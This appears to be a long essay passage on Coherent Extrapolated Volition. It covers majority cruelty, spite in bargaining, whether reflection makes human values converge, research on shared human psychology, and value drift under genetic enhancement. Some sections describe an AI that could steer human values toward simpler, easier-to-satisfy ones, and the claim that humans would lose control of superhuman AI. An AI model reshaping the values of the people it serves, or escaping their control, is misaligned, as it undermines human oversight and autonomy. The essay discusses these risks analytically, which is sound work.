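People's wishes can also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20 percent of people are kind, care about kindness, or would come to care about it if extrapolated. The other 80 percent would not vote for their own misery, but they might accept a rule that anyone who owns computing power can do anything with it, including creating and torturing innocent conscious beings. The 80 percent would lose nothing under this rule, and its victims would have no vote because they do not exist yet.

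The kind minority might be able to stop this, since CEV gives weight to strength of feeling. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but if the AI multiplied the number of people on each side by how strongly they felt, the 20 percent would win by objecting more than four times as strongly as the 80 percent approved. Most people would gain little from a right to torture, so a large difference in strength is plausible. Yet Yudkowsky assumed that the rule would pass. He also weakened the minority's protection by making his rules on coherence optional, so that a large enough majority could replace the programmers' first attempt. A selfish majority could use the same freedom to exclude everyone else from the extrapolation, and he called that "a real possibility".

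The genetic argument does not settle how likely this is. Nearly everyone could share a design that includes working machinery for both compassion and cruelty, and the 80 percent might still prefer to keep their cruelty. Yudkowsky thought that most people want to be better than they are and that this wish looks universal across cultures. But he called his grounds for thinking so "worthless reasoning", since history books seldom record the views of ordinary people.

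He had a better argument against dismissing other people as rotten. Anyone who does so is comparing them to something nicer that a human mind imagined. The extrapolation is supposed to consult the part of a person that recoils from bad outcomes. The argument shows that humans can make such judgments, but not how many would, because a member of the 20 percent who recoils from the torture rule learns only about his own reaction.

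Yudkowsky refused to solve the problem by writing a list of rights into the system. He guessed that at least three of any ten he wrote would be wrong, and he thought fixing the outcome in advance would amount to taking over the world. The programmers could decline to switch the AI on, or let a Last Judge decline for them, but they could not steer it.

The Arbital entry makes the case harder by supposing that 90 percent of people are selfish and enjoy their power enough to outweigh even a strong protest. By the same multiplication, the other 10 percent would have to feel more than nine times as strongly to outweigh them. The entry proposes that the AI should also extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, who could approve or reject humanity's verdict but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's interests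 if they had the power to. This gives the builders a small special role, which the original proposal tried to avoid.

### Identical minds with conflicting wishes

Selfishness is the simplest reason why similar minds may disagree. Two people with exactly the same psychology may both want to live in the only house on the lake. Each wants the house for himself, and they conflict because their wishes are, in general terms, identical. If one of them preferred the mountains, both could have what they want. The more alike selfish people are, the more often they will want the same scarce things.

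Extrapolation can deal with some of these conflicts. As Yudkowsky argued in 2001, rival claims to the house cancel out, and the AI can then act on what remains, such as both people's wish not to be killed. Wealth might also help. If an AI made everyone enormously rich, each person could have a lake and might use their remaining resources to help others.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, finds some force in this argument but offers evidence against relying on it. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 percent return, they could give away $800 billion a year without touching their capital, but they give about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that. Some selfish wishes also have no limit. A person may want twice as many years of bliss, or more galaxies than a rival has, and no amount of growth can give both rivals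 the larger collection. Unselfish wishes can also compete, as a commenter on the Arbital entry noted, because many people care about what happens in the world beyond their own lives, and satisfying one such wish takes resources that could satisfy another.

Spite is rarer than selfishness but could do more damage. The Arbital entry suggests that CEV could protect strong minority concerns, such as those of vegans, with something like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each view has limited influence and can use most of it on the issue it cares about most. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection to this from Thomas Cederborg. In the original model, if the parties fail to reach a deal, one chosen at random decides everything. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that for the other 99 percent a good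 outcome is worth 1 and this hell is worth −100. Without a deal, the 99 percent can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore do better to give the spiteful 1 percent all the resources in return for a promise not to build the hell.

Yudkowsky concluded that no one should start the bargaining from a random dictator. The example also shows that sympathy in nearly everyone may not be enough. A design that gives 99 percent of people enough sympathy to rule out such a wish is universal enough for most evolutionary psychologists, but under a badly chosen bargaining rule the other 1 percent could control the outcome.

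### Whether reflection would bring people together

CEV relies on the wishes people would recognize today and also on what they would want after a long process of learning and thinking. Two recent critics doubt that such a process would make people more alike.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied one of Yudkowsky's arguments about AI to human beings. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a powerful AI that optimized for almost the right values could produce a future worth almost nothing. If it had every human value except a dislike of boredom, for example, it might repeat one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith observed that some of his friends approve of such futures. If they would still approve after reflection, Yudkowsky's argument seems to put them in the same class as an AI that would fill the universe with paperclips.

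Carlsmith borrowed an image from the writer Scott Alexander to explain how people who seem to agree could end up far apart. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share a track for a while, then separate and end on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, moral theories all imply that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they diverge when taken to extremes. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, while some negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, would prefer an empty universe. These people may share bodies, genes, cognitive architecture and even friends. Carlsmith wrote that no one had shown such similarities to be enough to make people converge on reflection, and he called the belief that humans would converge convenient and undefended.

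He thought that a great many humans with complete power would produce a much better outcome than a paperclip machine would, but that the deeper problem is giving anyone complete power. People have always lived among others whose values they would not trust with the universe, and have relied on checks and balances as well as shared norms.

A reader replied that if people with different values are such a threat, ordinary population growth should alarm everyone, because each new person reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet hardly anyone, the reader argued, would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The reply is persuasive about equals, who can trade with and resist one another, but less so about CEV, which would give one combined set of wishes more power than any government has had.

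Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion more systematically. They think it unlikely that most people with power would, in good conditions, come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. People now agree that health, wealth and freedom are good partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology can supply them without limit, people will have to choose between the purposes. Someone who wants the most intense pleasure and someone who wants to fulfill as many preferences as possible both need healthy bodies today, but might eventually build very different worlds.

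They compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same place and walk 10 meters are bound to be close to each other, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. People have done little moral reflection so far, so their present closeness is weak evidence of where they would end up.

If two people start at the same place and each walk 100 miles in a straight line in opposite directions, they finish 200 miles apart. If each takes one-meter steps in random directions instead, the typical distance between them after 100 miles is only about 570 meters. If something also pulls each of them back by 1 percent of the way to the starting point at every step, they stay about 10 meters apart however long they walk. The psychological design that humans share might act as such a pull, though no one knows how strong it is. For example, people who had reasoned their way to a cruel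 conclusion might keep recoiling from it because they could still feel sympathy. If the design only determines where people start, it will not keep them together for long.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect shared human psychology to be too weak to produce convergence, at least if there are no moral facts independent of what people want. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would need to agree on which experiences are best, including among the vast number no one has ever had, and on what kind of brain or computer should have them. They compare relying on shared human preferences to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. They therefore find it implausible that humans would converge with one another while aliens and AIs would not. Either hardly anyone converges, or something outside human nature, such as the strength of the arguments, leads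 very different minds to the same conclusion, in which case psychological unity would be largely unnecessary.

CEV could make the divergence worse by respecting people's wishes about their own extrapolation. According to the essay, some people would accept only reflection that cannot question certain beliefs, such as those of their religion. Yudkowsky wanted each person extrapolated as that person would wish, so the AI might have to leave those beliefs in place even where more knowledge would have removed them.

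How serious these doubts are depends on what CEV is for. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that a future must hit a very narrow target to be nearly as good as possible, so small differences in values could make it much worse. They also imagine a list of improvements for each of two moral views, beginning with ending curable diseases and extreme poverty. The lists share many items before the views disagree. An AI that provided only emergency aid could work through the shared items and stop. But the Arbital entry describes CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, so the later items matter too.

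For those, Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade than in agreement. A group that wants an ordinary human paradise could take the Milky Way, and a group that wants the greatest total happiness could take the other galaxies within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, provided that neither could gain from threats. Such trades do not require people to be alike, and similarity can make them harder. Two people who care most about worship but follow different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer someone who cares mainly about the environment.

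## How alike human minds are today

Genetic engineering can end humanity's shared mental design only if people have one now, and some writers doubt that they do in any sense that matters. They object that an emotion such as pity can be universal and still vary in strength from nothing to a great deal, so the claim of psychological unity does not predict how much pity a stranger will feel.

The objection is right that some people feel pity more strongly than others. But a shared mechanism still predicts what arouses pity (a crying child, for example, but not a broken chair) and what people who feel it want to do. How much this helps CEV depends on how widely the strength of pity varies, which researchers have to measure.

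### The case from rapid evolution

Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) presented a case for psychological differences between human populations on LessWrong, a forum where most people accepted psychological unity. It summarized *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009), by Gregory Cochran, a physicist turned anthropologist, and the anthropologist Henry Harpending. Cochran and Harpending accepted that 50,000 years is probably too short for new complex adaptations. But small adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects, so they thought that populations in different places had probably evolved slightly different minds.

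Some of their evidence came from animals. Most dog breeds are no more than a couple of centuries old, yet a border collie learns a new command after about 5 repetitions, while a basset hound needs 80 to 100. A Russian scientist bred tame, friendly foxes in forty years. Evolution can also remove a trait much faster than it builds one. Fish in dark caves, for example, lose their sight within a few thousand years.

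But breeding only the tamest foxes is much stronger selection than usually occurs in nature, and even dog breeds differ less in behavior than their reputations suggest. Morrill and colleagues (2022), in *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes*, surveyed the owners of more than 18,000 dogs and found that breed accounted for only about 9 percent of the differences in behavior between individual dogs. No human group is known to have lived where fear or sympathy was useless, as eyes were for the fish that lost them.

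In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin found that about 85 percent of human genetic variation lies within populations. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026), an essay on Anthropology.net, reports that only 6.3 percent lay between the "races" that anthropologists then recognized, and that later studies have confirmed the general pattern. Cochran and Harpending also pointed out that this pattern doesn't imply that average differences between groups are small, though people often conclude that it does.

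Suppose that 100 genes each have a version that slightly raises some trait, and that this version makes up 60 percent of the copies in one population and 40 percent in another. Only 4 percent of the variation at each gene is then between the populations. But if each person had one randomly drawn copy of each gene, people would have an average of 60 trait-raising versions in the first population and 40 in the second. The standard deviation within each population would be about 5, so the two ranges would barely overlap.

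This happens only if the differences all lean the same way. If each is equally likely to lean either way, as when chance alone has changed the frequencies, the averages will typically differ by about 2 versions, less than half a standard deviation. Breeders made the differences between Great Danes and Chihuahuas lean the same way. For human minds, Cochran and Harpending's claims about the intelligence or submissiveness of particular peoples depend heavily on conjectures about which traits past occupations and rulers rewarded.

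### Universals and facial expressions

In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown listed several hundred features that ethnographers had found in every society they knew of, including gossip, jokes, promises, envy, and a distinction between right and wrong. The psychologist Steven Pinker reprinted the list in *The Blank Slate* (2002) and noted that it consists mainly of surface behavior, not the mental mechanisms behind it. Some items may be universal because people everywhere face the same problems. The list also includes both rape and its prohibition, so an AI could not use universality alone to decide which human tendencies to act on.

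Facial expressions seemed to be better evidence of shared machinery. LessWrong's summary of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay states that all human beings "employ identical facial expressions". The claim goes back to Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who in *Constants Across Cultures in the Face and Emotion* (1971) tested 189 adults and 130 children of the Fore people of New Guinea, most of whom had seen few outsiders. Each person heard a short story, such as one about a man whose child has died, and picked the face that fitted it from two or three photographs. The Fore mostly chose the face that Americans would have chosen, but did not reliably tell fear from surprise.

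Matching an emotion to a face is easy when there are only a few faces to choose from. In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron and colleagues (2014) instead let Himba people in Namibia sort photographs of faces into piles however they liked. The Himba tended to put smiling faces together, but they did not sort scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses by the expected emotions.

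A much larger study supports the weaker claim that people's facial expressions have much in common but are not identical. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and colleagues (2021) used software to analyze 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that expressions went with particular situations, such as weddings or fireworks, and that about 70 percent of this pattern was common to 12 regions of the world. The software had learned from the judgments of English speakers in India, so it may have missed expressions they would not recognize.

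### Values and moral judgment across cultures

Most early evidence about human psychology came from a narrow group. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan reported that 96 percent of the subjects in leading psychology journals came from countries with 12 percent of the world's population. They argued that these subjects were often unusual even in basic perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends. American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while the illusion hardly affected San foragers in the Kalahari.

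Larger studies have since found fewer differences between populations than earlier work might suggest. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 psychological experiments with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. About half of the original findings failed to replicate, usually everywhere they were tested, while the rest usually held up in most places. Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone (2025) have also challenged the cultural explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion, partly because some other animals see it too.

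People in different countries also give similar answers when researchers ask what they value. *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi, 2001) compared samples from more than 50 countries. In most samples, people ranked concern for those close to them, independence, and concern for everyone's welfare near the top, and power near the bottom. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2019) compared social groups, including nations and religious denominations, on 22 measures of values, moral attitudes and trust among 86,272 people. On average, the answers of two groups overlapped by more than 90 percent. Two bell curves of equal width overlap by 90 percent when their averages are a quarter of a standard deviation apart.

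But people who rank values in the same order may still disagree about what those values require. For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments of seven kinds of cooperative behavior, such as helping relatives, returning favors and respecting property. In 961 of 962 cases, people considered the behavior good. This suggests a common set of moral concerns, but it does not show how people choose between them when helping a brother means taking someone else's property.

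Awad and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 online volunteers in 42 countries whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. On average, 81 percent approved of switching the trolley to a track where it would kill one person, but only 51 percent approved of pushing a man in front of it. People preferred the switch to the push in every country, though the gap varied. Barrett and colleagues (2016) studied 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small and traditional, and found much more variation in whether people excuse a wrong because it was an accident. In some of these societies, a person's intentions made little difference to how others judged the wrong.

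Values can also diverge quickly. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev, 2024) analyzed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries' values grew further apart, especially on tolerance of homosexuality, divorce and other personal choices. Four decades is too short for genetic change to explain this, so the same mental machinery can produce increasing disagreement.

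### Heritable temperament and psychopathy

Genes contribute to differences between individuals. Researchers usually estimate how much by comparing identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary. If the correlation between twins on a trait is 0.45 for identical pairs and 0.25 for fraternal pairs, a simple estimate of heritability is twice the difference, or 40 percent. Vukasović and Bratko (2015) combined many studies and estimated the heritability of personality at about 40 percent. Hatemi and colleagues (2014) found a similar figure for political ideology in more than 12,000 twin pairs from five democracies.

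Two people may disagree about politics partly because they were born with different temperaments, but this need not mean their minds have different machinery. Heritability within a group also does not explain differences between groups. Height is highly heritable in both North and South Korea, but South Koreans are taller on average because they have eaten better.

Psychopathy, a lasting pattern of callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse, is a more serious candidate for a difference in mental machinery. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined 15 studies covering 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5 percent of adults are psychopathic. In the studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist, a demanding clinical assessment, the figure was 1.2 percent, which would be around 70 million adults worldwide.

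Many clinicians consider psychopathy a defect in the brain systems that normally make other people's fear and distress unpleasant to witness. In *The sociobiology of sociopathy* (1995), the psychologist Linda Mealey proposed that its most heritable form is instead an evolved strategy. On her account, frequency-dependent selection preserves the strategy in a small minority, because cheats do best when most people are trusting. Pullman and colleagues (2021) tested these explanations using handedness, since left-handedness is often more common among people with disorders that disrupt early brain development. Across 16 studies, psychopathic people were no more likely than others to be left-handed or ambidextrous. This result counts somewhat against a developmental defect, but it does not establish Mealey's theory, which also predicts that psychopaths have fewer surviving children as they become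 more common. Handedness data cannot test that prediction.

Psychopathy may instead be an extreme setting of ordinary machinery. Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched films of hands caressing, hitting or rejecting each other. The offenders' brains responded less in regions that were active when the men experienced similar treatment themselves. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. The mechanism for empathy seems to have been present in the offenders but not to have started by itself. The study is small, but its result is hard to reconcile with a missing mechanism.

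### Recent natural selection in ancient DNA

Cochran and Harpending wrote before geneticists could read DNA from thousands of ancient skeletons. David Reich's group at Harvard has since used such DNA to look for recent selection directly. *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA* (Akbari, Barton and colleagues, 2024) reported preliminary results from 8,433 people. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger sample of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over a span of 18,000 years.

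Selection is hard to detect mainly because gene frequencies also change when people migrate, mix with their neighbors, or happen to leave more children. For each variant, the researchers used people's genetic similarity to one another to predict how common the variant was in each person's population. They then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. A steady trend over time that ancestry cannot explain is evidence of selection.

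They found such trends at 479 places in the genome, each with a probability of more than 99 percent, and projected that the true number is at least 3,800. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks writes that the results confirm the 2007 model by him, Cochran, Harpending and others, in which human evolution accelerated within the last 40,000 years. So Cochran and Harpending seem to have been right about the speed, but selection was still weak in any one generation. Under the study's model, a variant with the median strength of selection would rise from 10 percent of gene copies to about 33 percent in 10,000 years. That is far below the nearly 100 percent that each gene in a complex mechanism needs.

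Genetic variants under strong selection were about three to eight times as likely as comparable variants to affect blood, immunity or inflammation, but no more likely to affect mental or psychiatric traits. This counts against theories that a few new brain genes transformed human psychology.

The dispute is mainly about many small genetic effects. A polygenic score adds up the variants associated with a trait in people today, weighting each by its estimated effect. Over 10,000 years, the average score rose by 0.74 of a present-day standard deviation for performance on intelligence tests and by 0.63 for years of schooling, and it fell by 0.74 for schizophrenia. Even taken at face value, these are changes of degree, since two bell curves 0.74 standard deviations apart still overlap by about 71 percent.

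There are good reasons to treat them with caution. *Quantitative Human Paleogenetics* (Irving-Pease et al., 2021) describes how several studies reported that selection had made northern Europeans taller, but later work found that much of that result came from ancestry differences the researchers had not fully removed. Akbari and colleagues also found an apparently overwhelming trend in the height score, which disappeared when they corrected for ancestry. Their trend for schooling remained after the correction. It also appeared when they used variant effects estimated in East Asians, whose ancestry patterns could not have produced the same error, but it was weak when they used comparisons within families. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, who was not involved, told The New York Times (2026) that the findings "still require a leap of faith".

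It is also unclear what trait selection favored. Bronze Age villagers did not go to school, and many of the variants associated with schooling today also go with a lower risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. The researchers found no trend in the score for brain volume. Most of the rise in the test and schooling scores happened more than 2,000 years ago, and in twentieth-century Iceland selection reduced the schooling score. Carlson, Rice and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic score accuracy in ancient samples*, add that modern studies can measure only variants that still differ between people, so a score may leave out variants that mattered in the past but have since disappeared or become universal.

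None of this shows that one living population has a higher inborn level of any mental trait than another. The study followed one region through time. Hawks reports that the same team found a similar pattern in about 1,800 ancient genomes from eastern Eurasia, and that evidence from Africa will be hard to get because DNA survives poorly in warm climates. He also warns that polygenic scores may estimate differences between populations poorly, because a variant that marks a nearby causal gene in one population may not mark it in another. Behavior differs enormously between places, and Turkheimer (2026) argues in *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence* that anyone who attributes part of that difference to genes needs a method for telling which part, which people who make such claims about races do not have.

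Genetic data are more informative about whether populations differ in their complex mental mechanisms. If a population had such a mechanism of its own, many gene variants should be nearly universal in that population and rare elsewhere. Akbari and colleagues note that earlier studies found only a handful of variants that are universal in one population and absent from another, hardly more than chance would produce. People on different continents therefore almost certainly share the same complex mental mechanisms, although the settings of those mechanisms may differ slightly on average.

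### Why differences in settings still matter

The differences researchers have measured so far between individuals and populations are best explained as differences in learning and in the settings of a shared mental design. Psychopathy might be an exception in some cases, and injuries and rare genetic disorders certainly disable parts of the design in a few people. Humans still share enough of it for it to serve as a baseline.

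CEV takes account of how strongly people want things, so differences in strength of feeling can decide its results even if everyone has the same mental machinery. In Yudkowsky's torture example, a kind minority that could only just block the rule would no longer be able to if its members felt somewhat less sympathy.

Small differences in a trait's average also have large effects at the extremes. Suppose that sympathy follows a bell curve and that the lowest 1.2 percent of people count as psychopathic. If the average fell by a quarter of a standard deviation, the old and new curves would overlap by 90 percent, but the share below the same threshold would rise to 2.2 percent. Under a badly designed bargaining rule, a minority of that size could use threats to force concessions from everyone else.

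Settings may even affect how people reflect. One reader of Sotala's post suggested that people with Asperger's syndrome, which doctors now diagnose as a form of autism, are more attracted to consistent moral systems and more willing to give up intuitions that conflict with them. The reader offered no systematic data. But when a principle people accept leads to a conclusion they find repugnant, some keep the principle and others keep the intuition. If this difference persisted during extrapolation, people who started with the same values and learned the same facts could still end up wanting different things.

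## Two views of what enhancement would do to human values

Today, people can change how strongly they or their children feel sympathy only through effort and upbringing. Writers who expect technology to change this disagree about what would follow. Some think that once people can alter their own motives, human values will drift until nothing we would recognize is left. Value drift here means a change in what people basically care about, not in their beliefs about how to get it. Others think that people with better brains would still be people, and that humanity needs some of them before anyone builds a superintelligent AI.

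### Life without the old limits

Kaj Sotala, who had argued for psychological differences between populations in 2010, later considered what technology might do to everyone. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) begins with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman gave RNA from a virus everything it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to fresh raw materials, and repeated the process. Outside the laboratory, the virus has to make a protein coat and infect cells, but this RNA only had to copy itself quickly, and shorter strands copy faster. After 74 rounds, the strands had lost most of their original length of about 4,500 bases.

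Sotala thought that people keep their human traits because their surroundings reward those traits, as the virus's surroundings had rewarded its long genome. He pictured human minds in a narrow region of a vast space of possible minds. People have separate brains, have to do their own thinking, and cannot rewrite their desires or copy their minds. Technology might lift all of these limits. People who linked their brains could coordinate better, but might stop being separate individuals. Sotala also borrowed two cases from Nick Bostrom. In one, people hand over arithmetic, then language, then personal decisions to outside programs, until no conscious experience remains. In the other, employers copy the best workers as software, and minds that only work come to outnumber those that enjoy music or friendship.

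His example about mood does not depend on competition. After a bad day, someone adjusts her brain to feel slightly better all the time. In her new mood, permanent bliss seems less repellent than it did before, so she makes another adjustment. Each change alters the judgment she uses to assess the next one.

Temptation and competition can work against each other. A person who is permanently content and does only the minimum needed to survive will not outcompete anyone. Only severe competition would strip away everything that does not help people survive or reproduce. Spiegelman's strands could not share resources or protect slow copiers, whereas a society can support people who spend their evenings on music. One of Sotala's readers remarked that human development had so far gone in the opposite direction. Another responded to the prospect of no longer being human by asking "And this is bad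 how?" in the LessWrong discussion of *Technology will destroy human nature*.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel expects parents to cause much of the damage. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, Hoel (2022) based his argument on a rule from evolutionary biology. A gene for altruism tends to spread if rb > c, where c is the cost to the altruist, b is the benefit to the recipients, and r is how closely they are related to the altruist. For full siblings r is one half, so a sacrifice with a cost of 2 units has to bring a sibling a benefit of more than 4. Hoel used an extended version, rb + Bₑ > c, where Bₑ is the benefit to the whole group, because groups of altruists may outcompete groups of selfish people. He acknowledged that biologists dispute how much selection between groups matters.

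Suppose that a generous temperament reduces its owner's success by 2 units, does nothing for relatives, and increases the group's success by 3. The extended rule favors generosity, but parents who choose genes to give their own child an advantage will consider the child's loss and ignore the group's gain. Hoel thought that parents who repeatedly preferred intelligence to empathy, or sex appeal to warmth, would undo what selection between groups had achieved. He also expected that people who knew they had been designed to be superior would despise everyone else.

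The argument identifies a pressure but does not show that it is strong. Many parents would want a kind child, if only because they have to live with the child. Choosing for intelligence also does not reduce empathy by itself. If different genes influence the two traits, parents who ignore empathy will have children with about average empathy. Empathy would fall quickly only if parents selected against it or if the genes that raised intelligence also lowered it. One reader replied to the concern about contempt that members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, do not seem to regard everyone else as subhuman.

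Hoel did not object to all enhancement. His "Shakespeare Test" is whether a future civilization could still appreciate Shakespeare and find something of itself in the plays. People who lived for centuries without disease on other planets might pass, since they could still have families, lovers and enemies. A single mind formed by joining billions of brains would fail. Hoel thought that present ethics offers no useful guidance about such a being, and that this is itself a reason not to create it. A reader took the opposite view of human nature, arguing that people care too little about distant harm and that removing this bias might save them and many other species. If people already wish they cared more about the future, CEV would have to count this change as an improvement.

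### An AI that changes the values it follows

Roger Dearnaley, a writer on AI alignment, thinks values could drift even if nobody is selfish and the AI does what people want. In his essay series *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, he divides human values into an inherited part and a part that comes from culture and experience. Cultures push values in different directions, so many of their effects cancel out in a worldwide average. The inherited part is nearly the same in everyone except the 2 to 4 percent of people he counts as psychopaths.

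The inherited part also limits how far a culture can change human values. A religion can preach celibacy, but each new child still grows up with a sex drive, and a few sects that succeeded in suppressing it have almost died out. On this account, the shared design works like the pull that kept the two walkers in the earlier example near their starting point. Genetic engineering could move the point that people are pulled back to. In Dearnaley's example, a fashion for blue cheese normally passes, but if parents edited their children to love blue cheese, those children would pass the taste on to their own children.

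Suppose that an AI's only goal is to find out what humans value and act on it. An intelligent agent normally protects its goal from change. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want anyone to die. But this AI's goal refers to human values, which the AI can influence. If people want one thing today and another tomorrow, partly because of what the AI did today, it can meet its goal both times by giving them what they want. Dearnaley compares this to programming a car to drive wherever the weather vane on its front points, even though the car's own motion affects the vane. The AI might even have a reason to make human values simpler, because simple values are easier to satisfy.

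He doubts that the AI could avoid the problem by leaving people's values alone. An AI that capable would change the society in which people form their values, just as chess programs have changed how people play and think about chess. It would also give people new ways to change themselves, such as gene editing, brain implants, and drugs that curb other drives as Ozempic curbs hunger. People might use these carefully, with good advice from the AI, and approve of every change.

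Small changes can still add up to a large one. Suppose each generation willingly changes 5 percent of its values, chosen at random. After 14 generations, less than half of the original values would remain, and after 50, only about 8 percent would. The first generation might be horrified by the values of the fiftieth, even though no generation had accepted more than a 5 percent change.

Dearnaley expects such changes to behave like a random walk in a space with very many dimensions, one for each way in which values can vary. If the steps really are random, values are unlikely to return to where they started. A random walk on a one- or two-dimensional grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually, but the chance is about 34 percent in three dimensions and only about 7 percent in eight. People would choose their changes for reasons, however, and recurring reasons might keep values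 in one region or bring them back. Dearnaley acknowledges that values could also settle down or go around in cycles. In a post more than two years after the original essay, he put the probability that human values will change beyond recognition at roughly 50 percent, which is a personal guess and not the result of a model.

CEV is less exposed to this feedback than an AI that keeps updating its picture of what living people want, because it begins by extrapolating the people who exist when it starts. But the initial dynamic can replace itself, and if its successor consults each new generation, the feedback can begin then. Dearnaley also doubts that an AI could extrapolate very far. To work out how people would develop together, the AI would have to forecast a culture shaped by future inventions and by the AI itself, and small errors would grow, as they do in weather forecasts. If the AI can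 predict only the near future, real events will decide what people value after that.

### Engineering away psychopathy and war

Dearnaley's series considers two small changes that many people would welcome. For the first, he supposes that psychopathy is mostly genetic, as some psychologists believe, and that doctors can prevent it by editing a child's genes soon after birth. Most people would want them to. Psychopaths would probably object, though they would not want everyone to resemble them, since they profit from being surrounded by trusting people, much as hawks profit from doves.

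The two sides have no obvious compromise. If 3 percent of people are psychopaths and an AI multiplies each side's numbers by its strength of feeling, the psychopaths' objections would have to be more than 32 times as strong as the majority's approval to prevail. That is unlikely, because the majority is afraid of them. Dearnaley therefore expects an AI that follows human values to help eliminate psychopathy over a few generations. He would support this with some unease, and he deliberately used the phrase "final solution" to stress that the change to human nature would be permanent. Afterwards, there would be no psychopaths whose wishes the AI had to count, so eliminating psychopathy would affect how it decided on a second change.

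His example treats psychopaths as a fairly distinct genetic type. Evidence that psychopathy may be an extreme form of ordinary psychological variation makes the example less realistic but strengthens his larger argument. If sympathy varies continuously, there is no natural point at which to stop treating people for lacking it. Once nobody is as callous as today's lowest 3 percent, people may find the new lowest 3 percent intolerable and want to treat them too.

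The other change would make war less likely. People in conflict often come to see the enemy as less than human, which makes killing easier. If one country removed this capacity from its citizens, a country that kept it would have a military advantage. Dearnaley therefore imagines a version in which people could dehumanize another group only after clear evidence that the group had already dehumanized others. If everyone had this version, nobody would dehumanize others first, except through a serious misunderstanding or very successful disinformation. Modified people would be only slightly slower than unmodified enemies to prepare for war, so the change could survive competition.

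Dearnaley calls this a fairly minor adjustment, but it might require a new complex mechanism to track who dehumanized whom first. Unlike natural selection, engineers could install all the parts of this mechanism at once, but until everyone had it, humans would not all share the same design.

He suspects that Yudkowsky would vote for the change, because CEV gives weight to who people wish they were. Fred, who hated Steve but hoped one day to be free of hatred, would presumably vote for it too. Someone who compares people's motives before and after the change will see value drift, while Fred would see the change as getting something he had always wanted.

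### The case for enhancing people first

The main argument for enhancement in this debate comes from people who fear AI more than altered humans. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that humans will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). They want governments to stop attempts to build one, and see making people more intelligent as a possible way forward during the pause. Much smarter researchers might work out how to build a safe AI, or recognize that they could not. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the institute, has made a more detailed case for enhancement since 2024, with particular attention to genetic methods.

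In 2001 Yudkowsky dismissed the chance that enhanced children would grow up before superhuman AI arrived, but he assumed that nobody would stop AI development. A long enough halt would give the children time to grow up first.

The case depends heavily on the design humans share. In Yudkowsky's illustration, programmers transfer only ten of a person's 245 drives to an AI, whereas a child with a better memory would presumably still develop all of them. If enhancement only gives a child more of the intelligence-raising gene variants that other people already carry, the capacities for love, guilt and boredom should develop as usual. Exceptionally intelligent people alive today have ordinary human emotions, which is some evidence that high ability does not require an alien mind, but weak evidence about people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

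For the plan to make sense, enhanced people only have to be less risky than a superhuman AI built by unenhanced people. Someone can therefore share Dearnaley's fear of the distant future and still want a few thousand much smarter researchers now. Much of the drift he describes would happen after superintelligence exists, with its help.

The plan's most obvious limit is time. A child conceived with edited genes at the end of 2026 would turn twenty in about 2047 and would still have to learn the field. Without a long halt to AI development, the enhanced generation would arrive too late to help. Methods that work on adults would be faster, if anyone could develop them. In a LessWrong discussion of altered humans, one commenter dismissed the whole subject on the grounds that an AI project would probably kill everyone first.

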